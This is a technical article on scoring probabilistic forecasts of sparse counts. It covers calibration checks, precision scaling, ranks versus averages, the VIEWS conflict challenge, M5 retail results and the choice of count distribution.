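As a rule of thumb, if a rare event is twice as likely as the forecast claims, the record needs to contain about 16 such events before the gap reaches two standard errors. For 3 or more sales of the shop item, that means 200 days. For an item that sells an average of 0.05 units a day, a Poisson forecast gives 2 or more sales a probability of 0.0012, and detecting a true probability twice as high takes about 6,600 days, or 18 years.

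Pooling a thousand such items would supply 6,600 item-days in a week. The items are not independent, though, because the same promotion or hot weekend affects many of them, so the check would need more than a week of data. Pooling can also hide errors that cancel, for example when forecasts are too wide for half of the items and too narrow for the other half.

Formal uniformity tests are awkward for both very small and very large samples. *Probabilistic forecasting of monthly dengue cases using epidemiological and climate signals* warns that they may have limited power in small samples, while *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* finds them too strict in practice, since even slightly miscalibrated forecasts fail. With 100,000 pooled and independent values, a forecast of 0.555 for an event with a true probability of 0.55 would be off by about three standard errors, yet the error is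 too small to change a shop's stocking decisions. For large datasets, the size of the deviation in the histogram seems a better guide than the p-value.

### Calibrated but uninformative

A forecaster who ignores weekends and issues the shop forecast every day of the year passes every check in this section. The forecaster even meets auto-calibration, the strongest standard that Resin and colleagues consider, which requires that outcomes on the days with a given forecast follow exactly that distribution. Here every day has the same forecast, and the outcomes over the year follow it.

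The forecaster who knows about the weekend pattern is equally well calibrated, but the difference in value is large:

| | Same forecast every day | Weekday and weekend forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected log score | 1.185 | 0.936 |
| Expected RPS | 0.510 | 0.358 |
| Units prepared at 9 to 1 | 2 every day | 1 on weekdays, 3 at weekends |
| Average daily cost | 2.34 | 1.75 |

The better-informed forecaster saves the shop a quarter of its costs. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) notes more generally that calibration doesn't penalize uninformative forecasts, and recommends proper scores to assess sharpness as well.

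An evaluator can find information missing from the forecast by grouping days by something other than the forecast itself. For example, sales are 2 or fewer on 98% of weekdays but only 77% of weekend days, so a 0.9 quantile of 2 is correct for the year as a whole but too low for weekends. This check finds the error only if the evaluator thinks to separate weekends from weekdays.

Held and Meyer's one-week-ahead forecasts of influenza-like illness in Switzerland, over 213 weeks, show that a model with a less even calibration histogram can still forecast better. The histogram for hhh4, a negative binomial model built for disease surveillance, had a peak in its first bin, which suggested some bias or too little spread. Prophet, a general forecasting tool from Facebook, had no such peak. Yet hhh4 had the better log score (7.71 against 8.03), and the root mean squared error of its point forecasts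 was less than a third of Prophet's (1,769 cases against 5,614).

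## What do average scores show when most outcomes are zero?

Evaluators usually average scores over many items, such as a retailer's thousands of products or the thousands of places an early-warning system covers. For most of these items, the count is zero on most days. The average score depends heavily on how high the counts usually are and on a few large outcomes, and it can depend surprisingly little on how good the forecasts are.

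### Fast and slow sellers

Even perfect forecasts get very different scores for different items. The table gives the expected scores of a forecaster who knows the exact Poisson distribution of each item's sales. The forecaster submits the whole distribution for the RPS and the median for the other scores.

| Average sales per day | Absolute error | As a share of sales | RPS | As a share of sales |
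|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 100% | 0.048 | 95% |
| 0.76 | 0.70 | 91% | 0.444 | 58% |
| 1 | 0.74 | 74% | 0.524 | 52% |
| 10 | 2.50 | 25% | 1.77 | 18% |
| 100 | 7.97 | 8% | 5.64 | 6% |

The fast sellers score worst when error is measured in units, but the slow sellers do when it is measured as a share of sales. The forecasts are equally good in every row. The scores differ only because the standard deviation of a Poisson distribution is the square root of its mean, so an item that sells 100 times as much has errors ten times as large.

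Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues at the retail software company Blue Yonder call this effect precision scaling in *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts* (2022). They warn that analysts routinely mistake it for a difference in forecast quality, for example when a report concludes that a model "fails" on slow-moving shoes and does well on dairy products. They consider an error of about 70% of sales excellent for an item that sells one unit a day, but 20% disappointing for one that sells 100. This is consistent with the table, where the lowest possible long-run error for the first item is 74%, and 20% is two and a half times the lowest possible error for the second.

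Scaled measures such as the MASE don't remove the effect, because it comes from the distribution of the counts, not the measure. Comparing two models on the same items is safer because the scaling affects both alike, but fast sellers still dominate an unscaled average. In the table, one item that sells 100 units a day adds as much to the total RPS as 118 items that each sell 0.05.

### Groups of equal forecasts

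Tichy and colleagues propose to compare like with like:

1. Sort the forecasts into groups with nearly the same predicted mean.
2. For each group, calculate the score that a perfect Poisson forecast would get, and treat it as the lower limit.
3. Set reference values above the limit for grades from "excellent" to "unacceptable". The user chooses them for one group, and the method rescales them for the others.
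4. Grade each group's actual score, then combine the grades into an overall rating.

The shop forecast has an expected RPS of 0.510, which is 15% above the Poisson limit of 0.444 for a mean of 0.76. The forecast for a group of fast sellers with a mean of 100 has an RPS of 6.48, which is also 15% above its limit. Comparing raw scores would make the second forecast look 13 times worse.

Evaluators have to group days by the forecast, not the outcome. If they group by actual sales, even a perfect forecast looks far too low on the days when 4 units sold.

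The Poisson limit assumes that many customers visit a shop, each buys the item with a small probability, and nobody buys two. The number sold then follows a binomial distribution, and the absolute differences between its probabilities and the Poisson probabilities sum to at most 2p²N, where N is the number of customers and p is the probability that each one buys. With 100 customers and a mean of 0.76, that bound is 0.012. Knowing each customer's probability of buying would hardly improve the forecast. If half of the 100 customers never bought the item and the other half were twice as likely to buy it, the variance would fall only from 0.754 to 0.748. A forecast becomes much sharper only if a few customers are almost certain to buy.

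Other departures from the Poisson assumptions make sales more variable, and forecasters cannot remove them. At the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's, customers buy 87.5% of units singly, 9.8% in pairs and 1.5% in threes. If purchases arrive at a steady rate and the remaining units sell in fours, the variance is 16% larger than the mean. The shop item's variance is 42% larger than its mean, so bulk buying on this scale would explain only part of the excess. Tichy and colleagues consider the Poisson limit unsuitable for bathroom tiles, which sell only occasionally, when someone renovates a bathroom.

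A score above the limit can therefore be due to the product rather than the forecaster. The shop forecast scores 15% above the limit even when it is exactly right. Scores can also fall below the limit. If demand for an item is Poisson with mean 0.76 but the shop stocks only one unit a day, it sells 0 or 1, and a perfect forecast of sales has an RPS of 0.249, compared with a Poisson limit of 0.351 for the same average sales of 0.53 a day.

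Tichy and colleagues applied the method to a baseline model on the M5 retail data and to their company's forecasts for Sainsbury's. In both cases, precision scaling was the main reason scores differed between groups of products. They have a commercial interest in showing that poor-looking scores for slow sellers are not caused by a bad model, but the arithmetic in the table above does not depend on their data.

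### When averages and ranks disagree

Fast sellers can dominate an average score for a whole collection. Two common ways to prevent this are to divide each series' score by a measure of its scale before averaging, and to rank the models on each series and average the ranks, which needs no scale. The two methods can rank different models first, and *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* explains why.

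Its main experiment drew outcomes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the right forecast was known. One model forecast exactly that distribution, and the other had a standard deviation of 0.85, which is too narrow. The experiment scored both models on 100,000 test sets of 4, 28 or 100 outcomes. The table shows how often the true model had the better score.

| Outcomes in each test set | CRPS (the RPS for continuous outcomes) | Quantile loss at 0.9 | Quantile loss at 0.99 |
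|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55% | 41% | 9% |
| 28 | 69% | 62% | 42% |
| 100 | 84% | 71% | 63% |

With two models, the one that wins on more than half of the test sets has the better average rank. At level 0.99, the wrong model therefore has the better average rank with 4 or 28 outcomes, and the true model does with 100. The true model had the lower average loss in all nine cases.

The true 0.99 quantile is 2.33 and the narrow model's is 1.98. When every outcome in a test set is below 1.98, the narrow model scores better because its forecast is closer to the outcomes. With 4 outcomes this happens 91% of the time, which is almost exactly the narrow model's share of wins. In the remaining test sets it loses by a much larger margin, because quantile loss at this level penalizes each unit of under-prediction 99 times as heavily as a unit of over-prediction. Ranks don't reflect the size of these losses.

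The shop item behaves in the same way. At level 0.99 the shop forecast says 4 and the Poisson rival says 3. On the 97% of days with 3 sales or fewer, the rival's loss is lower by 0.01. On the 3% of days with 4 sales, it is higher by 0.99. Suppose that an evaluator has 10,000 such items and that the shop forecast is right for all of them:

| Days in the test | Items on which the rival scores better |
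|---|---|
| 4 | 89% |
| 12 | 69% |
| 28 | 43% |

The rival scores better on most items if the test has 22 days or fewer, although its expected loss is 62% higher. Adding items makes this wrong conclusion look more certain, and only more days per item can correct it.

Other summaries that don't average the scores fail for the same reason. With two models, the win rate (the share of series on which a model comes first) is equivalent to the average rank. With 4 outcomes at level 0.9, the median loss was 0.305 for the narrow model and 0.316 for the true one. The geometric mean of each model's score divided by a reference model's score also favoured the narrow model, even under the CRPS when there were 4 outcomes. Svetunkov and Boylan had earlier found the same conflict in the M5 data, where the negative binomial model at level 0.99 was among the best by the mean loss and among the worst by the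 median.

### Poisson against negative binomial on real demand

The second experiment in *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* compares Poisson and negative binomial forecasts on three collections of real series with many zeros, using test lengths from one period up to the longest available.

| Collection | Series | Longest test | Average time between periods with demand | Choice by ranks at 0.975 | Choice by ranks at 0.995 |
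|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 | 30,490 daily | 28 days | 6.2 days | Poisson in short tests, negative binomial in long ones | Poisson |
| Auto | 3,000 monthly | 6 months | 1.3 months | Poisson | Poisson |
| RAF spare parts | 5,000 monthly | 12 months | 9.8 months | Poisson | Poisson |

The average scaled loss chose the negative binomial at both levels, in all three collections and at every test length. (For the RAF parts, one passage of the article says that ranks chose the Poisson and another that they chose the negative binomial. The article also says that a longer test might have switched the choice to the negative binomial, which fits only the first.)

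The true distribution for these products is unknown, so the real data can't prove that the average was right. The article assumes that the negative binomial is correct because longer tests and earlier research favour it. That is plausible for the upper tail but doesn't hold at every level. In the M5 data, both methods ranked the Poisson higher at levels 0.75 and 0.835, and the negative binomial higher under the RPS. The simulation is stronger evidence for averaging, and the real data mainly show that the conflict also arises in practice.

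### Choosing the divisor

Many forecasters prefer ranks because they distrust the choice of scale. The article therefore tried three divisors:

- the average error of the naive forecast, as in the MASE;
- the series' average past value;
- the average score that the past values, used as a forecast distribution, get on the same past data.

All three divisors led to the same choice between the two distributions every time, and the percentage gap between the models was broadly similar. The article still recommends checking a conclusion with at least two divisors, which takes little effort.

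The three divisors can cause problems even when they agree, because all of them can be tiny for the slowest series. Suppose an item sold one unit in 1,000 days of history and then sells one more during a 28-day test. A forecast that gives no sales a probability of 0.999 has an average RPS of about 0.036 in the test. Dividing that by the naive error gives 18, and dividing it by either of the others gives 36. The same divisions give 0.5, 0.67 and 1 for the shop item, so one sale of a product that almost never sells counts as much as at least 35 ordinary items.

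An evaluator can avoid this by dividing the total score of many series by the sum of their divisors. On a mixed collection, the fast sellers then dominate the result again. This problem largely disappears within one of Tichy and colleagues' groups, where every forecast has a similar mean, so the two remedies work well together.

Neither remedy shows whether a gap between two models is large enough to matter. With tens of thousands of series, even trivial gaps tend to be statistically significant under the Diebold–Mariano test, the usual test for comparing two forecasters' average scores. The article leaves this problem open.

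### Forecasting deaths in armed conflict

Zeros are more common in the data of the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by researchers at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and Uppsala University, than in a shop's data. In the 2023/24 VIEWS prediction challenge, teams forecast the number of deaths each month in armed conflicts involving a state, as recorded by the Uppsala Conflict Data Program. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes 24 contributions from 13 teams.

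Teams could forecast for whole countries worldwide or for half-degree grid cells (about 55 by 55 km near the equator) in Africa and the Middle East. Zeros make up 87% of the monthly outcomes for countries and 99% for cells. Each forecast is a set of up to 1,000 simulated death tolls. The teams forecast each year from 2018 to 2023 using data up to the previous October. They then forecast the real future, from July 2024 to June 2025, using data up to April 2024.

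Hegre and colleagues asked for distributions because a mean hides the risk that matters most. A place with a 1% chance of 120 deaths has an expected toll of 1.2, and so does a place with a 60% chance of 2 deaths, but a government would prepare for them very differently. (Their article gives the second place a 60% chance of one death and says that the means are equal. That mean is actually 0.6.)

The challenge uses three scores. The main one is the RPS, computed from the simulated tolls on the ordinary scale. An earlier VIEWS contest used the logarithm of deaths plus one. The organisers dropped the logarithm because adding one is arbitrary and because they expect the ordinary scale to reward models that predict more than zero.

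The second score is a log score over 11 bins: 0, 1–2, 3–5, 6–10, 11–25, 26–50, 51–100, 101–250, 251–500, 501–1,000 and more than 1,000 deaths. To avoid infinite scores, the evaluator adds one simulated toll to every bin:

score = −log₂((n + 1) / 1,011)

where n is the number of the 1,000 simulated tolls in the bin that occurred. The best possible score is 0.014 and the worst is about 10. The organisers acknowledge that this score is proper only for the bins, and only without the added tolls. The addition matters more here than in the shop example, because the probabilities are so small. A forecaster who gives a 0.2% chance to 1–2 deaths, and the rest to zero, gets the best expected score by reporting about half that chance, and one who believes in less than 0.1% should report none. In effect, the evaluator credits a forecast of certain peace with a 1% chance of violence, which is close to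 the actual share of violent cell-months.

The third is the interval score for a 90% interval. If a forecast gives violence a probability below 5%, both ends of its interval are zero, and the score is 20 times the number of deaths. A forecaster who sees a 4% risk therefore gets the same interval score as one who sees none.

### How close a forecast of zero comes

The organisers' simplest benchmark predicts zero deaths everywhere. Its RPS is the number of deaths, so its average score is the average death toll per cell and month. Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2026), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, entered the challenge with models that first estimate the probability of any deaths in a cell and then a distribution for how many. Their "global" model, which covers all 13,110 cells at once, compares with the benchmark as follows:

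| Year | RPS of forecasting zero | RPS of the global model | Gap | Gap as a share of the first column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.1444 | 0.1300 | 0.0144 | 10.0% |
| 2019 | 0.1154 | 0.1010 | 0.0144 | 12.5% |
| 2020 | 0.1319 | 0.1180 | 0.0139 | 10.5% |
| 2021 | 0.9398 | 0.9246 | 0.0152 | 1.6% |
| 2022 | 1.1375 | 1.1274 | 0.0101 | 0.9% |
| 2023 | 0.2236 | 0.2147 | 0.0089 | 4.0% |

The model's scores rise and fall with the death toll. Mittermaier and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.99998 between its yearly RPS and the number of deaths. Six points, two of them far above the rest, can easily produce a high correlation, but the pattern is clear without it. The sevenfold rise in the model's score between 2020 and 2021 doesn't mean the model became seven times worse, because wars also raised the zero forecast's score and the model's lead over it stayed at about 0.014.

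A short calculation shows why forecasting zero is so hard to beat. If the true cumulative probabilities are F(k), the expected RPS of a perfect forecast is the sum of F(k)(1 − F(k)). The expected RPS of forecasting zero is the mean, which equals the sum of 1 − F(k). The gap between them is

Σ (1 − F(k))²

Each term 1 − F(k) is at most q, the probability of any deaths, so the gap is at most q times the mean. If every cell had the same 1% chance of any deaths, even a perfect forecaster could beat the zero forecast by at most 1%. For the shop item, which sells on 45% of days, the perfect forecaster's lead is 33%.

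A forecaster can do better only by identifying where the risk is high. If the global model is calibrated, its 10% lead in 2018 means that it gave violence an average probability of at least 10% when cells are weighted by their expected deaths, compared with about 0.8% when they are weighted equally. This difference reflects real skill, although the lead looks negligible in the table.

The lead is clearer in the log score, which for 2018 is 0.068 for the global model and 0.092 for the zero forecast. The log score depends mainly on how many cell-months had any deaths and hardly at all on how many people died, so one catastrophic war can't dominate it.

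Mittermaier and colleagues report a log score of 0.86 for conflictology, a benchmark that uses a cell's last 12 monthly tolls as its forecast, while Hegre and colleagues report 0.08 for the same benchmark. The scores probably differ because Hegre and colleagues expand small samples to 1,000 before adding one toll to each of the 11 bins. Without that step, a perfect forecast of a peaceful month, with 12 zeros and 11 added tolls, scores log₂(23/13), or 0.82. The model still beats the benchmark's score of 0.08, but only by a small margin.

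### Do small gaps matter?

To find out what a gap of 0.01 means, Mittermaier and colleagues simulated outcomes with the same share of zeros as the real data. For 2018, this gave 1,277 violent cell-months out of 157,320. A "perfect" forecast was a Poisson distribution centred on the actual toll. They then made the forecasts worse by swapping some forecasts for violent cells with all-zero forecasts from peaceful cells, and by adding random errors of up to 50 deaths.

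Without random errors, the ranked probability score (RPS) for 2018 ranged from 0.007, when every violent cell had the right forecast, to 0.172, when only 10% did. Each drop of 10 percentage points in that share raised the RPS by about 0.018 for 2018 and 0.027 for 2023. The best model beat the best benchmark by 0.007 on average, which is equivalent to forecasting about 4 percentage points more of the violent cells correctly in 2018, or 3 in 2023.

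Mittermaier and colleagues conclude that the improvement is real and not random variation. The simulation translates the gap in scores into more intuitive units and shows that the whole useful range of the score is narrow, but it does not test whether chance could have produced the gap. That would require measuring how much the gap varies between months or conflicts. The global model beat the zero forecast by a similar amount in all six years, which is stronger evidence that the improvement is real.

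In the country forecasts, a few events decide the average score. Another of the organisers' benchmarks repeats the last known death toll, with a little Poisson variation. It beat the zero forecast in four of the six years, but its average RPS over all six was 158, compared with 57 for zero. Nearly all of the difference comes from 2023, when the benchmark repeated each country's toll for October 2022 throughout the year and scored 679. Ethiopia and Ukraine account for nine of the ten worst monthly scores of the zero forecast. Ranking the forecasts by year would hide the size of the benchmark's errors in 2023. The average is therefore the right choice for a user who fears large errors, but with so few large wars it is a very noisy estimate of a model's future performance.

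The published standings for forecasts of the real future are incomplete. In February 2025, PRIO reported that the conflictology benchmark led at both the country and the grid level, and that the models from Mittermaier's team were next at the grid level. Mittermaier and colleagues now report that their models finished first among all contributions at the grid level. The benchmark was not a contribution, so it is unclear whether their models also overtook it. The organisers had planned a separate evaluation article for late 2025. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report on a related project, says that the challenge closed in 2025 and refers readers to an online leaderboard for the results.

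### Scoring only the violent cases

If zeros swamp the score, an obvious remedy is to leave them out. Mittermaier and colleagues did this for one of their comparisons. They ranked their global model and five benchmarks in each country and year, and then repeated the exercise using only countries with at least one death that year. The average ranks by RPS were:

| Forecast | All countries | Countries with deaths |
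|---|---|---|
| Global model | 3.70 | 2.43 |
| Zero everywhere | 2.08 | 3.24 |
| Last 12 months, cell and its neighbours | 2.32 | 2.83 |
| Last 12 months, cell only (conflictology) | 2.38 | 3.55 |
| Last value with Poisson variation | 2.60 | 4.24 |
| Draws from 20 years of history | 4.85 | 3.91 |

The global model ranks fifth on the full list and first on the restricted one. In 32 of the 80 countries, nobody died in any of the six years. The benchmarks mostly predict no violence with certainty in those countries and tie for first place. The global model always assigns a small probability to violence, so it ranks last there, even if its RPS is worse only in the fourth decimal place.

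The argument for the restricted list is that forecasts matter most where violence occurs, and that a model shouldn't fall in the rankings for assigning a tiny risk to a peaceful country. The second point is convincing, but the problem comes from using ranks, which treat a negligible loss like a large one. Averaging the scores would solve it without dropping any countries.

The argument against is the one that applied earlier to scoring only the days with 3 or more sales: choosing cases by their outcome makes a proper score improper. The damage does not require a dishonest forecaster. Suppose that an evaluator scores the shop item only on days when something sold, and that the shop forecast is right:

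| Forecast | Expected RPS on days with sales |
|---|---|
| Shop forecast | 0.828 |
| Poisson rival | 0.768 |
| "Always sells at least one" | 0.455 |

The wrong forecast beats the right one because it gives zero sales too low a probability, and the evaluator has discarded the days that would have revealed this error. The last forecast scores best, although it is wrong on 55% of days, because it divides the whole probability among 1 to 4 sales in the correct proportions. Similarly, evaluating models on a restricted list of countries favours those that raise too many alarms, because false alarms in peaceful countries are not penalised.

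Mittermaier and colleagues use a milder version, selecting whole countries and years. Most cells in a violent country are still peaceful, so false alarms there affect the score. They also tuned their models on all the data rather than the restricted list. Their result is reasonable evidence that the model does better in countries at war, but selecting cases this way would be a bad rule for choosing the winner of a contest.

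One safer way to reduce the influence of the zeros is to select cases using information available before the forecast, such as whether a country had deaths in the previous year. The score stays proper because a forecaster can't gain by misreporting on cases chosen in advance. But selecting by previous deaths leaves out new wars in peaceful places, where Hegre and colleagues think early warnings are most useful.

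Another way is to score separately whether anything happens and how much happens if something does. For the second part, the evaluator removes the forecast's probability of zero, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and scores the result on the non-zero cases only. This is proper for the rescaled distribution because it describes only those cases. On days with sales, the rescaled shop forecast has an expected RPS of 0.455 and the rescaled Poisson forecast 0.480, so the correct forecast again scores better.

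With the log score, the two parts add up exactly to the full score. The rival's gap of 0.052 per day consists of 0.014 for whether anything sells and 0.038 for how much sells. For models like those of Mittermaier and colleagues, which estimate the two parts separately, the split would also show which part needs improvement.

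## Do elaborate models beat simple quantile forecasts?

The simplest quantile forecast needs no model. A shopkeeper takes the smallest count that covers sales on at least 90% of past days, which is the in-sample 0.9 quantile. This takes almost no computing and can reproduce any pattern in the daily counts, including customers who buy in threes. It assumes only that tomorrow resembles a day drawn at random from the past. Elaborate models are meant to improve on that assumption, but for single slow-selling products the improvement is often small.

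### The M5 competition

The largest public test is the uncertainty track of the M5 competition, which ran from March to June 2020. Entrants received 1,941 days of sales of 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores and forecast the next 28 days at 12 levels of aggregation, from one product in one store up to Walmart's total sales. For each series and day they submitted nine quantiles, from 0.005 to 0.995, made up of the median and both ends of the central 50%, 67%, 95% and 99% intervals. The score was quantile loss divided by a measure of each series' scale, with more weight on products that brought in more money.

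Januschowski, Wang and colleagues, in *Forecasting with trees*, call the dominance of gradient boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, perhaps the contest's most eye-catching result. The winning team used them and scored 0.154. De Rezende and colleagues (2021), in *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales*, describe a much simpler entry that came sixth of 909 with 0.162 and was the best of all entries at forecasting single products in single stores.

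The organisers' benchmarks, including ARIMA (a classical method that extrapolates from recent values), used normal distributions, which suit small counts badly. Kolassa's *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition* (2021) therefore scored in-sample quantiles on the same data. The table compares them with the entry by de Rezende and colleagues.

| Series | In-sample quantiles | De Rezende and colleagues | Lead over in-sample quantiles | Lead over ARIMA |
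|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 0.501 | 0.081 | 84% | 49% |
| One department in one store | 0.464 | 0.175 | 62% | 13% |
| One product, all stores | 0.387 | 0.304 | 21% | 6% |
| One product, one store | 0.312 | 0.264 | 15% | 13% |

Total sales run to tens of thousands of units a day and closely follow weekly and seasonal patterns, so forecasts that ignore the date do very badly. For one product in one store, the best of 909 entries did only 15% better than a method that just sorts and counts past sales. Weighting by revenue probably overstates the models' advantage slightly even there, because higher-revenue products tend to sell faster, which makes their patterns easier to detect.

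### What the better models add

The natural suspicion is that in-sample quantiles lose because they lack a proper count distribution. Kolassa's other benchmarks show otherwise. Each of them fits one fixed distribution to a product's whole history, and these are the scores for single products in single stores:

| Forecast | Score |
|---|---|
| Poisson | 0.360 |
| Negative binomial (or a relative of it, where sales are not overdispersed) | 0.349 |
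| Poisson with extra zeros | 0.327 |
| Negative binomial with extra zeros | 0.312 |
| In-sample quantiles | 0.312 |
| In-sample quantiles, separately for each weekday | 0.310 |
| ARIMA, with a normal distribution | about 0.30 |
| De Rezende and colleagues | 0.264 |

The last entry also uses a negative binomial distribution, but its mean changes over time, and its loss is 24% lower than the fixed version's. The model updates each product's average sales every day, giving recent days more weight, and multiplies that average by factors for the weekday, the month, the day of the month and events such as Easter. ARIMA's mean also changes, which is presumably why it scores slightly better than every fixed count distribution despite its unsuitable normal distribution.

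De Rezende and colleagues calculated the calendar factors for a whole department in a store and applied them to every product in it, since a single slow-selling product sells too little to show its own seasonal pattern. In *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees*, Long, Bui and colleagues (2023) went further by forecasting only groups of products and dividing each forecast among the products by their past shares of sales. This method would have placed in the M5's top 50.

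Ziel (2021), in *M5 Competition Uncertainty*, modelled sales with seven count distributions, all using the same inputs: recent sales, sales a year earlier, the weekday, the item and the store. The negative binomial had an 8.4% lower average quantile loss than ARIMA on single products, and the Poisson had an 8.1% lower loss. Two other distributions did worse than ARIMA. Choosing the distribution separately for each of 100 groups of similar products raised the improvement over ARIMA to 10.5%, close to the roughly 12% achieved by the best competition entries.

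The Poisson's near tie is surprising because almost all the M5 series are overdispersed. It happens partly because the score gives the upper tail little weight. In the results of de Rezende and colleagues, the 0.975 and 0.995 levels together contribute only about 5% of the total loss, so a tail that is too thin adds little to it. This average is therefore a poor basis for choosing a distribution when a shop stocks for the 0.99 quantile.

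### Five collections, level by level

*Intermittent time series forecasting* reports separate scores for the upper quantile levels on more than 40,000 series from five collections. Scores are scaled by the loss of in-sample quantiles on the past data, so 1 means the future was no harder to predict than the past. Each cell lists the score for in-sample quantiles first, then the score for TweedieGP. This model, by Damato and colleagues, estimates a smooth curve for each series' changing mean and was generally the strongest of the four models fitted to one series at a time.

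| Collection | History | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 | 1,941 days | 1.84, 1.75 | 1.71, 1.44 | 1.54, 1.25 | 1.38, 1.16 | 1.24, 1.17 |
| Carparts (car parts) | 45 months | 1.07, 1.05 | 1.12, 1.05 | 1.19, 1.09 | 1.26, 1.17 | 1.79, 1.54 |
| Auto (vehicles) | 18 months | 1.19, 1.19 | 1.31, 1.30 | 1.48, 1.42 | 1.80, 1.63 | 4.16, 2.62 |
| RAF (aircraft parts) | 72 months | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.02 | 1.10, 1.15 | 1.24, 1.26 | 2.12, 2.10 |
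| UCI (online shop) | 76 days | 3.07, 3.08 | 3.09, 3.10 | 3.20, 3.18 | 3.51, 3.46 | 7.06, 7.07 |

At the median, the model's advantage is at most 5%. At the 0.99 quantile, it is 37% for Auto, 14% for Carparts, 6% for M5 and practically nothing for RAF and UCI. RAF and UCI have the most zeros, with demand in only about one period in ten.

At level 0.99, the four single-series models beat in-sample quantiles in eight of 20 comparisons across the five collections, so an elaborate model chosen at random probably would not have beaten the simple forecast. The worst result came from a model with a normal distribution, which scored 11.02 on Auto, compared with 4.16 for in-sample quantiles.

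### Why sorting and counting is hard to beat

A slow-selling item's record gives a model little to learn from. A spare part that sells 0.1 units a month sells about seven units in six years. If those sales are Poisson, the standard error of the estimated mean is 37% of the mean, which is too large to tell whether demand is rising by 20% a year. Any such trend that a model estimates from this record will be mostly noise.

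Every sensible method also forecasts 0 at quantile levels below the share of zeros, so many of the forecasts are the same whichever method is used. At higher levels, a range of means can give the same forecast. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is 2 for every Poisson mean between 0.54 and 1.10. If a model correctly detected that the shop item's mean had risen by 30%, from 0.76 to 0.99, the shop would still prepare 2 units.

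In-sample quantiles forecast poorly when demand has changed. Suppose an item sold an average of 2 units a day last year and sells 0.5 a day now, with Poisson sales in both periods. The 0.9 quantile of the combined record is 3, but the correct one is 1. If a missed sale costs 9 and an unsold unit costs 1, preparing 3 units costs 2.52 a day on average, compared with 1.57 for preparing 1. Using only recent days would remove the old sales but leave a shorter record.

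Seasonality is a similar problem, and the simple remedy is to split the record by weekday. In Kolassa's test this barely helped single products (0.310 against 0.312), either because their weekly pattern is weak or because each weekday then has only a seventh of the data.

### How much history does a 0.99 quantile need?

With fewer than 100 past observations, the in-sample 0.99 quantile is the largest value on record, because fewer than 99% of the observations are smaller. The same is true of the 0.995 quantile with fewer than 200 observations. Collecting 100 monthly observations takes more than eight years, and none of the monthly collections in the table is that long.

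The table shows how this affects the loss for the shop item, which has a true 0.99 quantile of 4 and sells 4 units on 3% of days. It gives the average quantile loss at 0.99 for a forecaster who uses in-sample quantiles and for one who fits a Poisson distribution to the same record, assuming that the shop forecast is right and that days are independent. The lowest possible loss is 0.032.

| Past observations | Chance that the in-sample quantile is 4 | Loss of the in-sample quantile | Loss of the fitted Poisson |
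|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 42% | 0.063 | 0.049 |
| 45 | 75% | 0.039 | 0.047 |
| 72 | 89% | 0.034 | 0.046 |
| 365 | 99.5% | 0.032 | 0.050 |

With 18 observations, even a Poisson forecast, which has the wrong shape, beats the in-sample quantile, because it uses all the data to guess at a tail that hasn't yet appeared in the record. By 45 observations the in-sample quantile is ahead. After a year it is almost perfect, while the extra data has only narrowed the Poisson estimate around the wrong value.

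The shop item is an easy case because it never sells more than 4. For a product with occasional large orders, a reasonable minimum seems to be about ten observations beyond the quantile, which means 1,000 observations in total at level 0.99. The estimate's true coverage is then typically within 0.3 percentage points of 99%.

This fits the results for the five collections. On M5, with more than five years of daily data, TweedieGP gained most at level 0.9 (19%), where a moving mean helps, and much less at 0.99. On Auto, with 18 months of data, nearly all the gain was at the top levels. But on UCI, with 76 days of data and very sparse demand, both methods' loss at 0.99 was about seven times the loss of in-sample quantiles on past data, and fitting a distribution did not help.

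### Neural networks

A network trained on thousands of series can learn patterns that a single series is too short to show. *Intermittent time series forecasting* compares six networks, training each ten times from different random starting points. The most accurate overall was TiDE, a small network without the attention mechanism of transformers. It beat the single-series models at every quantile level on M5 and Carparts, and generally at levels 0.8 to 0.95 on the other datasets. At 0.99, TweedieGP was competitive with TiDE but not better. On RAF, in-sample quantiles gave the best forecasts at levels 0.8 and 0.9.

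Bigger networks did not score better. PatchTST, a transformer, scored 0.28 worse than TiDE on average on Auto and 0.32 worse on UCI when both used a negative binomial distribution. On M5, the scores of the five networks included in this comparison were within 0.02 of one another.

The gradient boosted trees were unstable and inaccurate in this study, although trees had won the M5. The two findings are compatible because M5 entrants could use prices and calendar events and had months to tune their models. Here, the trees were given only past sales, dates and the identity of the series, and their data was not rescaled as it was for the networks.

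The study picked its best networks by their scores on the test data, which makes them look slightly better than they are. It also left out models pretrained on other series. The test of TimesFM-3 described earlier scored only point forecasts on simulated demand, so it doesn't show how well such a model would forecast the 0.99 quantile of real low counts.

### Negative binomial or Tweedie?

The output distribution matters mainly in the far tail. A negative binomial distribution has two parameters, so its mean and variance determine everything else. For the shop item, its probability of zero sales must be 0.531. The Tweedie distribution has a third parameter, so with the same mean and variance its probability of zero can be anything up to about 0.59. It models total sales as the sum of a Poisson number of purchases, each of a random size. Totals above zero are therefore continuous, and the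 forecaster has to round them.

Damato and colleagues fitted the same model with each distribution. At levels from 0.5 to 0.95, the two scores never differed by more than 0.03 on any collection. At 0.99 they did:

| Collection | In-sample quantiles | Negative binomial | Tweedie |
|---|---|---|---|
| M5 | 1.25 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Online retail (333 days) | 3.02 | 3.22 | 2.98 |
| Auto | 4.32 | 2.45 | 2.56 |
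| Carparts | 1.86 | 1.65 | 1.56 |
| RAF | 2.12 | 2.21 | 2.09 |

The negative binomial lost to in-sample quantiles on two collections. The Tweedie never did, but its lead over the negative binomial was modest, and on Auto the negative binomial scored better. The scores don't exactly match the earlier table because the study selected its series a little differently.

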